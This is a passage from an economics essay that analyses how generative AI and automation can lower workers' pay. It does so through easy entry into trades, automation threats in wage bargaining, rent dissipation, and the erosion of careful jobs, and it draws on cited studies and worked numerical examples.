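Britain's hand-loom weavers are a classic example of falling pay in a trade with easy entry. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines produced large amounts of cheap cotton yarn, which created more work for weavers. People could learn weaving easily and do it at home with little equipment, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), there were 184,000 hand-loom weavers in 1806, and they earned about 240 pence a week, roughly twice the pay in cotton factories. By 1820 there were 240,000, and they earned 99 pence, about a fifth less than factory workers.

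Weavers' incomes also bought less food. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy with a week's income. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse largely to the power loom, a factory weaving machine. The timing makes it doubtful that the power loom fully explains the early fall in pay. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when factories employed about 11,000 weavers, fewer than one for every twenty who worked by hand. By then, hand weavers' pay had more than halved while their number was still growing. Much of the early fall probably came from people crowding into a trade that was easy to enter, and competition from machines lowered pay further.

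The weavers fit premise 2 only in part, because their trade was already easy to learn when pay was high. Pay fell because the balance between the number of weavers and the demand for their work changed. Many stayed because they had few alternatives. Factories were hiring too slowly to absorb them, and some weavers disliked factory discipline. Easy entry threatens pay much more when workers have no better jobs to move to.

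### Two months' experience instead of six

The best workplace evidence that AI can shorten training comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and people on the same team got access at different times. The researchers could therefore compare each worker's results before and after getting access, and compare them with the results of colleagues who did not have it yet.

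The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and workers could ignore it. It ran on GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. Its developer trained it on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of the company's top performers, so it could pass on some of their methods to other workers.

Workers with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced workers. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

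The workers also seem to have learned from the software. When it failed, those who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than before it arrived, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This is encouraging evidence that using AI doesn't always wear skill away, though the study covers months, and skill may erode over years. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. New workers also appeared less likely to quit, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues are less sure of this result because managers chose who got access.

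Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so it is unknown whether anyone's pay changed. They also had no data on whether the company began to hire less skilled people. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats an hour, made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's take-home pay. They believed the assistant may have raised these bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise a target when too many people reach it.

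Raising the target for a bonus could hurt the best workers most. Suppose an expert and a novice each need to solve two problems an hour to earn a bonus. The expert solves 2.2 and the novice 1.8. With an AI assistant, the expert still solves 2.2, but the novice solves 2.3. If the company then raises the target to 2.25, the novice gets the bonus and the expert loses it, despite working as well as before. Experts' pay could therefore fall even if the company doesn't cut the basic wage or hire anyone new.

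### Translators who correct machines

Many translators now correct a machine's draft instead of writing their own, which the industry calls post-editing. In a 2025 survey by the company GTS Translation, 48 percent of translators did this frequently and another 40 percent occasionally. About half said that AI had significantly changed what clients expected to pay, and only 14 percent saw no effect on prices. In the 2024 European Language Industry Survey, most freelance translators reported falling prices, for the first time in the survey's history and despite inflation. Post-editing also has its own rates. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) asked about these rates in Belgium separately from those for translation and revision.

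A lower rate per word does not always reduce a translator's income. Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour, earning $30 an hour. If post-editing a machine draft pays 5 cents a word, the translator has to correct 600 words an hour to earn the same. A good draft may make that possible, but a bad one can take almost as long to fix as translating from scratch. At the faster speed, the translator also needs twice as many words of work to fill the week. Measuring how translators' earnings have changed therefore requires data on speed and workload as well as rates.

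It is also unclear how well translators fit premise 2. Someone who corrects a translation still has to know both languages and notice when a fluent sentence is wrong. If drafting was the easy part of the job, automating it should have raised the value of the remaining expertise. Pay could fall because drafting was a scarce skill, and people who write less well can now compete as correctors. But it could also fall because each text needs fewer hours of the same skill, or because clients accept uncorrected output. Only the first explanation depends on more people being able to do the job, and price surveys cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

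### Paying less because the worker used AI

Pay might also fall because people think that someone who used AI deserves less. *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 studies in which 3,346 participants consistently lowered the pay of workers who used AI tools. A later version, *The AI Penalty* (2026), covers 13 studies with 4,956 participants. The result held in imagined situations and when participants decided real payments to gig workers. The penalty appeared at different levels of perceived quality, so participants were not just responding to worse work.

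Participants believed that AI users had put in less effort and contributed less of the central idea. Workers who did the main creative part of the task themselves avoided most of the pay penalty. The penalty was also smaller when a contract barred the payer from reducing their pay.

A client who believes AI software did most of the work may push for a lower rate, even if no new competitors have entered the trade. If newcomers have entered, the client may find one willing to accept that rate. The effect is probably smaller for employees on a fixed salary than for freelancers who negotiate each job.

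*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model for a task. Such reactions give workers a reason to hide their use of AI. A freelancer who hides it may keep charging the old price, at least until rivals who work just as fast start to charge less.

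### When newcomers gain more than incumbents lose

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb object that a tool which lowers experts' pay can be good for workers overall, because it opens better jobs to other people. Whether workers gain overall depends on how many newcomers there are and what they would have earned elsewhere.

Suppose N incumbents earn a wage of w₀, which falls to w₁ after the tool arrives. Then n newcomers join from jobs that paid v. If the incumbents stay, and pay in other jobs does not change, two conditions matter:

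- Total pay in the occupation rises if (N + n)w₁ > Nw₀.
- Workers as a group gain if n(w₁ − v) > N(w₀ − w₁).

The second condition is harder to meet because it subtracts the pay newcomers gave up. Suppose 100 reporters' pay falls from $40 an hour to $30 when amateurs who previously earned $22 can do the same work with an AI editor. Once 34 amateurs have joined, total pay for reporting is higher than before. But the original reporters have lost a total of $1,000 an hour and each newcomer has gained only $8, so workers as a group gain only if more than 125 newcomers join. With 80 newcomers, statistics would show employment and total pay in reporting rising, even though workers had lost more than they gained.

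The inventory clerks may well pass both tests. If hours per worker stayed the same, their total pay more than doubled from 1980 to 2018, despite the lower wage. Even if all 538,000 original clerks had stayed and taken the full cut of $1.87 an hour, the 942,000 extra workers would have needed to gain only about $1.07 an hour each to offset the loss. They would have needed to gain more if the original clerks' pay would otherwise have grown along with other people's. Accounting clerks' hourly pay, by contrast, rose by 39 percent, but their total pay fell by about 5 percent because there were so many fewer of them.

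The number of hand-loom weavers would have had to grow by about 140 percent between 1806 and 1820 to keep their total pay constant. It grew by 30 percent, and their total pay fell by almost half.

Whether lower wages raise or reduce workers' total pay depends largely on demand. Total pay rises when a 1 percent fall in the wage leads employers to hire more than 1 percent more workers. That seems plausible for a service that many people want but cannot afford, such as legal advice. It is less likely for news articles, because readers have limited time. Customers also gain if firms pass on the savings, and most customers are also workers, but a cheaper subscription will not make up for a reporter's loss of $10 an hour.

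Some workers lose even when the overall effect is favourable. In the model that Autor and Thompson use, automation always increases output and raises pay in jobs that need no expertise, but it never makes everyone better off. The people most at risk are those who have already spent years learning a skill. A 50-year-old specialist has less time than a student to train for another career, and fewer years to benefit from it. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that real wages across the British economy probably did not begin to improve until the 1830s, when a weaver who had been 30 in 1806 was well into his fifties.

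## Bargaining when the employer could automate instead

A worker's pay can fall even if they keep doing all the same work. Under premise 3, the employer only has to be able to manage without them. For example, a newspaper that has only found out what an AI editor would cost is already in a stronger bargaining position at the next pay talks.

### How the threat enters the wage

Economists often describe pay talks with a simple formula:

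wage = b + β(y − b − f)

Here y is the value of the job's output, and b is the worker's outside option. The firm's outside option is f, the profit it would make by automating the job. β is the worker's share, between 0 and 1, of what the two sides gain by dealing with each other.

The worker and the firm produce y together. Apart, the worker would have b and the firm would have f, so they gain y − b − f by working together. The worker gets b plus a share β of that gain, and the firm gets f plus the rest.

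Suppose a day's output is worth 100, the worker could get 40 elsewhere, and β is one half. If the firm has no profitable way to automate, f is 0. The gain from working together is then 60, so the worker earns 70 and the firm keeps 30. If a machine that would earn the firm 25 comes on the market, f rises to 25, the gain shrinks to 35, and the wage falls to 57.5.

The firm's profit rises to 42.5 without buying the machine. That is more than the firm would have earned with the machine, so it is better off keeping the worker. Counting machines or layoffs would therefore miss this effect of automation.

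The same thing can happen if the firm's alternative is a novice with an AI tool, so premises 2 and 3 overlap here.

The formula also implies that workers with a larger share lose more. If β were 0.8, the same machine would cut the wage from 88 to 68, compared with a cut from 52 to 47 if β were 0.2. Workers who bargain well still earn much more, but a larger part of their pay depends on the firm's lack of alternatives.

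### When automation destroys value

In the first example, the threat of automation moves 12.5 a day from the worker to the firm, and their combined total stays at 100. The result is different if the wage cannot fall.

Suppose a contract fixes the wage at 70. The firm makes 30 by employing the worker, so it automates once f exceeds 30. But the worker could produce only 40 elsewhere, so replacing the worker raises their combined total only if f exceeds 60. When f is between 30 and 60, the firm gains less than the worker loses. If f is 45, the firm gains 15, the worker loses 30, and the total falls by 15. Lower prices for customers would not make up the difference, because the firm has only its gain of 15 to pass on.

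A pay cut to any wage between 40 and 55 would leave the worker better off than losing the job and the firm better off than automating. The formula gives 47.5. The threat of automation therefore costs the worker 22.5 if the wage can fall, and 30 if it cannot and the worker loses the job.

A firm and a worker might fail to agree on a pay cut for several reasons. The contract may cover many workplaces, most of which face no threat of automation. Managers may worry that staff would put in less effort after a cut, since firms sometimes pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere to encourage effort. Or the worker may not believe the machine is as good as the firm claims.

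### Lost rents in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that American firms have automated in this wasteful way on a large scale. In their model, each demographic group has a base wage, and some jobs pay a rent on top of it because of union contracts, licensing rules, social norms or employers' need to motivate workers. Extra pay for danger or special skill does not count as rent. Two equally able people can therefore earn different wages because only one of them has a job that pays a rent.

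Suppose two tasks each take an hour. One pays the base wage of $20, the other pays $27, and a machine could do either for $24. Firms will automate only the $27 task. Automation therefore tends to remove the better-paid jobs even when inventors produce equally good machines for both kinds. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the result rent dissipation.

The firm saves $3 an hour in this example. The worker moves to a $20 job and loses $7 an hour, so together they are $4 worse off. They lose $4 because the machine costs $24 and frees an hour of labour that is worth only $20 elsewhere.

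Automating jobs that pay rents can be inefficient, even though the rents make labour artificially expensive. Firms that have to pay $27 an hour hire only as long as an extra hour of work brings in at least $27, so the economy already has too few of these jobs, and automation leaves it with even fewer. Better machines for tasks that machines already do don't directly remove any of these jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also derive a formula for what happens to a group's average pay. In the simplest case, where groups do not compete for each other's tasks, it is:

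% change in average wage = (% change in output)/λ − δ/λ − (µ_A/µ − 1)δ

- The first term is the benefit from a larger economy, which needs more of everyone's work. λ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another.
- The second is the loss from having fewer tasks to do. δ is the percentage of the group's work that machines take over.
- The third is the loss of rents. µ_A is the average ratio of pay to the base wage in the automated jobs, and µ is the same ratio across all the group's jobs.

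If machines take over 10 percent of a group's work, and the rent ratio in those jobs is 35 percent above the group's average, the third term lowers the group's average pay by 3.5 percent. The term is zero if the rent ratio in the automated jobs equals the group's average.

The theory predicts that the biggest losses will fall on people who are well paid for their group but not at the very top. The lowest-paid members of a group have no rents to lose, and some of the best-paid may have jobs that machines cannot do. In American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest negative effects between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group.

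Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked for rents more directly. A job probably pays a rent if it pays more than similar people earn elsewhere, if people who lose it take a large pay cut, or if few people quit. By these measures, American workers moved towards lower-rent jobs over the period, and the groups most exposed to automation moved furthest. The results held when they controlled for unpleasant working conditions and minimum wages.

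They estimate that the jobs people lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' opportunity cost. The loss of this extra pay, or rent, accounts for a fifth of the decline in exposed groups' relative wages. Automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for the groups' labour and 10 from lost rents.

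Cost savings from automation raised productivity by an estimated 3 percent over 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that, leaving a net gain of 0.3 to 1.3 percent. Rent dissipation could therefore explain some so-so automation, with firms buying machines mainly because their workers were well paid.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that workers' rents, the pay they receive above what they could earn elsewhere, do not adjust. If workers accept lower pay when a machine becomes available, they keep their jobs and the economy avoids wasteful automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this exception, but they take the movement of workers out of high-rent jobs as evidence that pay did not adjust enough. Their data end in 2016, and the losses they describe fell mainly on people without college degrees. Generative AI may instead threaten the rents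 of lawyers and programmers, who may be more or less willing to take a pay cut.

### Evidence on the threat itself

The model of rent dissipation leaves out workers who keep their jobs but accept lower pay. Leduc and Liu (2024) focus on these workers in a model where firms and job seekers take time to find each other and a firm can automate instead of hiring. In this model, the threat of automation grows stronger when the economy is doing well, which is when workers could otherwise ask for higher pay.

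The bargaining formula shows how this could work. Suppose a boom raises the value of output from 100 to 120 and the worker's outside option from 40 to 50. Without a machine, the wage rises from 70 to 85. But a machine's output also sells for more in a boom, so f might rise from 25 to 40. The wage then rises from 57.5 to 65, half as much as it would without a machine.

Because wages respond so weakly in Leduc and Liu's model, unemployment and job vacancies swing more over the business cycle. This helps explain why both vary so much more than wages, a pattern that standard models struggle to reproduce. *Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of their work, used the same mechanism to explain why American wages grew slowly after the 2007–2009 recession even when unemployment was historically low. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) concluded that automation had contributed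 substantially to the fall in the labour share, partly through the threat of automation.

A model can show that the threat is a possible cause of slow wage growth, but other causes could also explain slow growth in the same years. Comparing workers who face different levels of threat gives more direct evidence. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined American survey data on pay with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. Pay was lower in occupations where the threat was greater, and it rose less with experience in the occupation. The effect was stronger in labour markets with more union members.

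Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, studied German manufacturing, where workers at the average firm receive 79 cents of each extra euro their work brings in. He measured the threat of automation by each local labour market's exposure to industrial robots, using variation in exposure that local conditions probably did not cause. In parts of East Germany where unions were weaker and workers had trouble reaching other jobs, he found that more exposure gave employers more power over workers in routine jobs.

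These results seem to conflict, since one study found a larger effect where unions were strong and the other found a larger effect where they were weak. One possible explanation is that strong unions affect pay in two opposing ways. Under the formula, they win a larger share for their members, who then have more to lose when the firm's alternatives improve. But they might also prevent the firm from using those alternatives. The first effect may have been more important in the United States, and the second in Germany. The studies also measured different things: Arnoud looked at the level of pay, and Byambasuren at how much of the value of their work people receive.

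Neither study perfectly isolates the effect of the threat. Occupations that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, which would also lower pay. A region exposed to robots usually has some robots already, so its workers may be competing with people who have lost their jobs to them.

### Empty threats and other employers

The formula may exaggerate how much the threat of automation lowers the wage. At a wage of 70 the firm makes 30, so if the machine would earn it only 25, the worker can refuse a pay cut, knowing the firm would lose money by automating. In a stricter version of bargaining theory, an outside option affects the wage only when it is better than the deal already on offer. The wage then stays at 70 until f passes 30, and after that falls only enough for the firm to make as much with the worker as it would with the machine.

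| Profit from automating (f) | Wage by the formula | Wage if only credible threats count | If a contract fixes the wage at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | Worker stays |
| 25 | 57.5 | 70 | Worker stays |
| 45 | 47.5 | 55 | Firm automates |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | Firm automates |

The formula fits best when talks could break down for good, because the firm might then end up using the machine. The stricter version fits better when both sides know they will eventually reach a deal. In either version, a good enough machine lowers pay, but a mediocre one may not.

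Both versions also assume that everyone knows what the machine can do. A worker who overestimates it, perhaps after reading about layoffs elsewhere, may accept a pay cut that the firm could not have forced, while one who underestimates it may hold out for too much and lose the job. AI software is usually cheaper to try than an industrial robot, so the firm and the worker may find out sooner whether a threat to automate is real. Any estimate of the firm's profit from automating still has to subtract the cost of checking the software's work and fixing its mistakes.

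Competing job offers can protect a worker's pay even when the firm's threat to automate is credible. If the worker in the example gets an offer worth 70, the firm has to pay at least that much, and the formula gives 72.5 even with f at 25. The threat's effect on pay therefore depends heavily on whether other employers can automate the job too.

Suppose the worker's best alternative is the same job at another firm for the same pay, but changing jobs costs the equivalent of 30 a day. Until automation is possible, the wage is 70 and the outside option is 40, as before. Then every firm in the trade becomes able to automate for a profit of 25. The first firm cuts pay to 57.5. Once the others do the same, the outside option falls to 27.5, which lets the first firm cut pay to 51.25. The process continues until the wage reaches 45, so the worker loses 25 rather than the 12.5 lost in the first cut,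 even though no firm has bought a machine or replaced anyone.

The worker can escape this falling wage by moving to a trade that AI does not threaten. If a job in that trade is worth 40, the wage stops falling at 57.5. A translator who could also teach therefore has a stronger bargaining position than one who can only translate.

Firms may also start to compete harder for staff, since they now make 55 a day from each worker instead of 30. In the example, pay would return to 70 if extra vacancies reduced the cost of changing jobs from 30 to 5. In Leduc and Liu's earlier version, the option to automate similarly makes a vacancy more valuable to a firm, so firms create more vacancies. Leduc and Liu still conclude that the threat of automation holds wages down during expansions.

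WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), a German technology news article that draws on a Reuters report, describes remarks that Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), made in Dublin in October 2026. Lane said inflation was twice the bank's 2 percent target but wages had not risen in response. He said companies were hiring few people, which made it harder for workers to demand compensation for higher prices. He added that AI's potential to replace some kinds of workers could also weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce labour's share of income.

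Lane's evidence on inflation, wages and hiring shows that European workers were in a weak position, but it does not show that AI caused this, and Lane said that AI had not yet changed labour market trends. In the formula's terms, Lane had evidence of a low b and a reasonable worry about a rising f.

US data give some reason to doubt that the threat of automation holds down pay. *AI and the US labour market* (Pommer, 2026), an ECB analysis, found that the risk of replacement by AI had no significant effect on US wage growth after 2019. It also cites ECB surveys in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely to be hiring. But comparing more and less exposed workers could miss a threat that weakened all workers at once, and may not capture the effect of AI's large improvements late in that period.

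### Does the weakness come from policy or technology?

The objection that the underlying problem is employers' power, rather than technology, depends on an interpretation of recent history. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that pay has grown slowly for most Americans because of deliberate policy choices, while unions declined and the federal minimum wage lost value. They think that technology had little to do with this and that blaming it distracts from the real causes.

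Their argument fits the formula fairly well. Unions raise the worker's share, β, while low unemployment and good social insurance raise the outside option, b. With the machine's profit at 25, the wage would return to 70 if β rose from 0.5 to about 0.86, or if b rose from 40 to 65. Policy could therefore cancel the threat's effect on the wage, but the change would have to be large.

A better outside option would also make automation less harmful when it happens. Suppose b is 65, the wage is 70, and the machine improves until it would earn the firm 45. The firm automates and gains 15, while the worker loses only 5, so the total rises by 10. In the earlier example, where the outside option was 40, the same machine lowered the total by 15.

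A minimum wage of 70 would work differently because the firm would still automate once f passed 30. Workers can also bargain over automation itself, as Hollywood screenwriters did in 2023 when they won limits on studios' use of AI.

Chau and Kanbur, in *Employer Power, Labor Saving Technical Change and Inequality*, built a model in which the effect of labour-saving technology on inequality depends crucially on how much power employers have. In a July 2026 speech on the website of the BIS, an organisation of central banks, Lane said that how much workers gain when AI makes them more productive would depend on their bargaining power and on institutions.

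But bargaining power may itself depend on technology. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, measure it by how much a worker would lose if they lost their job. They argue that technological change, globalisation and the decline of manufacturing have reduced labour's share mainly by making job loss more costly. If so, the Economic Policy Institute is right that power is what matters, but technology has helped change it.

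Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates are harder to reconcile with the institute's position, because if automation caused half the rise in inequality between groups, it was more than a distraction. But they measured inequality between groups, while Bivens and Zipperer wanted to explain why wages grew slowly for most workers. Unions and policy had also created many of the rents that automation removed. If machines took over jobs in unionised factories, technology caused some of the decline in union membership, although policy still influenced whether unions could organise the jobs that replaced them.

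To test the two views against each other, researchers need to compare workers who share the same laws, unions and job market but whose jobs AI threatens to different degrees. If technology weakens workers by itself, pay should fall for the more threatened group soon after the tools improve, even at firms that have not bought them. Policy is unlikely to explain such a fall, because it rarely changes that quickly or for one occupation at a time. If the institute is right, the more threatened group should lose little or no extra pay where unions are strong and jobs are plentiful, and workers with little power should do badly whether or not AI threatens their jobs.

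To test for weaker bargaining, researchers would have to follow the same people in the same jobs and measure both their pay and the value of what they produce. Average pay in an occupation is not enough, because it also falls when less expert people join or when customers want less of the work. If people's pay fell while the value of their work held steady, weaker bargaining would be the likely cause. The loss should also be largest for people who earn more than they could elsewhere, since others have little extra pay to lose.

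Byambasuren's results come closest to supporting the institute, because the threat of automation increased employers' power in places where workers were already weak. But even there, robots had an effect that weak unions alone did not. Arnoud's results favour the other view, since American workers in more unionised markets lost more. A sudden improvement in AI translation that reached staff translators in several countries in the same month would be a good test. The institute's argument implies that pay would fall mainly in the countries with weak unions, while the formula allows for larger cuts where unions had won the most.

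## When good-enough output makes careful jobs unprofitable

AI can make a worker's job worse even if the worker keeps every task and faces no new competitors. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) trace this to the extra pay that employers must offer to get careful work, since they often cannot see how much care someone takes. If AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, that extra pay has to rise, and a firm may settle for passable work. This could weaken workers under premise 3 even if no machine could replace them.

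### The price of care

Suppose a sound story is worth $100 to a newspaper and a flawed one is worth nothing. A reporter who works carefully, phoning a second source and reading the documents, always produces a sound story. One who does the minimum produces a sound story with probability q. The editor learns whether the story is sound but not how carefully the reporter worked, so the newspaper can base pay only on the result.

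Careful work costs the reporter cH in effort and minimum work costs cL, both measured in dollars. The reporter's outside option is u. The newspaper can offer one of two jobs:

- For minimum effort, it pays a flat wage of u + cL, just enough to keep the reporter.
- For careful work, it pays only when the story is sound. The wage is the larger of (cH − cL)/(1 − q) and u + cH.

The first part of the careful wage makes care worthwhile. At a wage of w, a careful reporter nets w − cH, while a careless one collects the wage with probability q and so nets qw − cL on average. Care is at least as attractive as carelessness only if w(1 − q) is at least cH − cL. The second part, u + cH, keeps the reporter from leaving.

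Suppose a newspaper earns $100 from a good story and pays its reporter only for good ones. Careful work always produces a good story, while minimum effort does so 60% of the time (q = 0.6). The reporter values the effort of careful work at $30 (cH) and minimum effort at $10 (cL), and could net $10 in another job (u). A wage of $40 would be enough to keep a careful reporter, but the newspaper has to pay $50 to make care worthwhile, because at any lower wage the reporter would net more from minimum effort. At $50, the newspaper makes a profit of $50, compared with $40 if it asked for minimum effort. The reporter nets $20, which includes a rent of $10 over what the other job offers.

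This rent exists because the newspaper can't fine the reporter. If it could fine the reporter $10 for each flawed story, it could pay $40 for each sound one and get the same care with no rent. Fahn and colleagues rule out such fines by assuming pay never falls below zero.

### How AI raises the price

Now the reporter gets an AI tool that drafts quickly. The effort cost of minimum work falls from $10 to $2. Careful work still involves the phone calls and the documents, so its effort cost falls only from $30 to $28.

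At the old wage of $50, a reporter would net $22 by checking carefully and $28 by not checking. The reporter therefore stops checking, and the newspaper's average profit drops to $30. To get careful work again, the newspaper would have to raise the wage to $65, which would leave a profit of $35. If it accepts careless work and pays a flat $12, it makes $48.

It therefore offers the $12 job, and the reporter nets $10. The newspaper is $2 worse off than before AI and the reporter is $10 worse off, although the tool made both kinds of work easier.

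Fahn and colleagues call the careful job a good job and the other a bad job. The two jobs may contain the same tasks but differ in how much judgment and responsibility the worker has. A firm that has stopped paying for judgment has little reason to let workers use much of it, and will tend to standardise the work. This gives an economic reason for the deskilling that Braverman described.

The result depends heavily on the reporter's outside option:

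| Outside option | Job after AI | Wage, before and after | Profit, before and after | Reporter's net, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Minimum effort | $50, $7 | $50, $53 | $20, $5 |
| $10 | Minimum effort | $50, $12 | $50, $48 | $20, $10 |
| $22 | Minimum effort | $52, $24 | $48, $36 | $22, $22 |
| $30 | Careful | $60, $65 | $40, $35 | $30, $37 |
| $40 | Careful | $70, $68 | $30, $32 | $40, $40 |

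When the reporter's outside option is $5, the newspaper gains and the reporter loses. When it is above $23, the careful job survives, and the reporter benefits at first because the newspaper has to pay more for careful work. A better outside option protects the careful job because it raises the flat wage dollar for dollar, while the careful wage stays at $65 until the outside option passes $37.

If a sound story were worth more than $132.50 instead of $100, the newspaper would keep the careful job even with the outside option at $10. Careful jobs are therefore most at risk where mistakes cost the employer little and workers have few alternatives.

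### Why AI spreads even when both sides lose

A newspaper that controlled whether its reporters used AI would not adopt it if the outside option were $10. But an editor can't easily tell whether a reporter used a chatbot for a first draft. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only about 40 percent of firms had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, while employees at more than 90 percent used personal AI tools for work.

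As long as the pay scheme stays the same, using AI raises a reporter's net pay from $20 to $28. Reporters lose later, when the newspaper redesigns the job. Refusing to use AI at that point would make things worse, because a reporter who does the $12 job without it nets only $2. Reporters might all prefer a ban on AI, but none of them can prove to the editor that they are complying.

When the outside option is $5, the newspaper has its own reason to bring in AI. It gains $3 per story while the reporter loses $15, so its gain is too small to pay the reporter to agree. A works council with the power to block the tool could protect the careful job in this case.

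### How other employers' choices feed back

So far the outside option has been fixed. In the second part of their paper, Fahn and colleagues let it depend on the jobs other firms offer and how long it takes to find one.

Suppose an unemployed reporter gets a benefit worth $10, and the outside option is the average of that benefit and what a reporter nets in a job. Before AI, a reporter nets $20 in a careful job, so the outside option is $15. After AI, a reporter would net $37 in a careful job, which would raise the outside option to $23.50, just enough for careful jobs to survive.

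But careful jobs now earn newspapers only $35 instead of $50, so newspapers advertise fewer of them and reporters take longer to find one. If the careful job's weight in reporters' outside option falls from 50 to 40 percent, that option drops to $20.80, and newspapers switch to the minimum-effort job. Since that job leaves reporters no better off than unemployment, their outside option falls to the $10 benefit. Profit settles at $48, still below its level before AI, so newspapers advertise fewer vacancies than they did before AI, and employment falls.

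For some levels of benefit, either careful jobs or bad jobs can sustain themselves. When other firms offer careful jobs, outside options stay high, which makes careful jobs worth offering. Bad jobs at other firms have the opposite effect. A firm may prefer to offer careful jobs as long as enough others do, so this is not a strict race to the bottom. In *The Incentive Reset*, Fahn and Gong (2026) warn managers that each firm finds it harder to sustain a culture of excellence as more firms offer bad jobs.

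Public policy could therefore increase the combined total that firms and workers receive, as well as move money from firms to workers. With the reporter's outside option at $10, the newspaper and the reporter together end up with $58 after AI. If better benefits raised that option to $24, the careful job would survive and the total would be $72, although someone would have to pay for the benefits.

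Fahn and colleagues assume that firms make take-it-or-leave-it offers. They expect careful jobs to survive more often where workers can bargain, because a firm that has to share the gains from cutting rents has less reason to destroy value to cut them.

### What should happen to bonuses and pay gaps

The model predicts two changes for workers with poor outside options. Pay that depends on results should shrink, even for people who seem to do the same tasks as before. Differences in performance and pay within the same job should also shrink, as everyone settles at an acceptable standard.

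The prediction about bonuses is a better test than the one about pay gaps, because pay gaps would also narrow if AI simply helped weaker workers catch up. That alone would give firms no obvious reason to replace bonuses with a low flat wage. The model also implies that performance pay should rise in some careful jobs that survive, so an average across all jobs could hide both effects.

Fahn and Gong give the example of a consulting analyst who used to need days to research and write a credible market report and can now produce a passable one in an afternoon. They advise firms that want excellent work to tie more of the analyst's pay to results AI cannot replicate. If adequate work is enough, they advise lowering the pay, which is what the model predicts such a firm will do.

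### Does AI make passable work easier than careful work?

Everything above depends on AI cutting the cost of one kind of work more than the other. If AI had cut the cost of both by $8, the newspaper would have kept the careful job at $50, and the reporter would have netted $28 instead of $20.

Fahn and colleagues support their assumption partly with studies in which weaker workers gained most from AI, such as the customer-support study. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found the same pattern among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants had to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap shrank to 0.14.

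This evidence supports the assumption only indirectly, because the studies compare stronger and weaker workers, while the model compares the same person working carefully and carelessly. A tool could help novices most and still make careful work easier for everyone.

Cruces and colleagues compared people by how long they worked. Among those who relied heavily on the AI assistant, people who spent less time than the median scored as well on the task as those who spent more. But when everyone later answered questions about the task without AI, those who had spent longer scored much higher. Participants chose how long to work, so this comparison does not prove that the extra time caused the difference, but it is consistent with a boss being unable to tell from the finished work who took care.

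The most direct test is *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025). The model draws on this paper, and Jin Li is an author of both. In the experiment, 219 professional and student artists each had up to 150 minutes to illustrate a passage from a novel, and then did a second illustration. One group could use an AI image generator for the second, while a control group worked without AI both times. Chen and colleagues recorded the work and had experts rate snapshots taken every 15 minutes.

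Artists reached an average score of 53 out of 100 in 15 minutes with AI and in an hour without it. But after an hour with AI, further work brought almost no improvement, and among artists who used the full 150 minutes, AI made no significant difference to quality. AI greatly reduced the time needed to make a decent picture but left the time needed for an artist's best picture about the same, which is very close to the model's assumption.

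The artists responded as the model would predict. Access to AI cut their working time by 24 minutes on average, and 77 percent spent less time than on their first picture. They still seemed to stop when another quarter of an hour added little, but with AI they reached that point sooner. Quality fell for 36 percent of them, even though they were competing for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

However, average quality rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance, and some of the artists whose second picture was worse would probably have done worse without AI too. Time spent also stopped predicting quality when artists used AI. If extra hours no longer improve the picture, a client loses little by not paying for them, and a shorter job may simply be efficient. In the model, value is lost only if care still improves the work and the employer has trouble buying that improvement.

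### Effort on the job

Other evidence suggests that people use some of AI's benefits to reduce their effort. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that the time surveyed workers saved with AI had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). These are workers' own estimates, and they could also have used the saved time to improve quality. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention as the AI improves by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs, some with algorithmic recommendations. The recruiters often reduced their effort.

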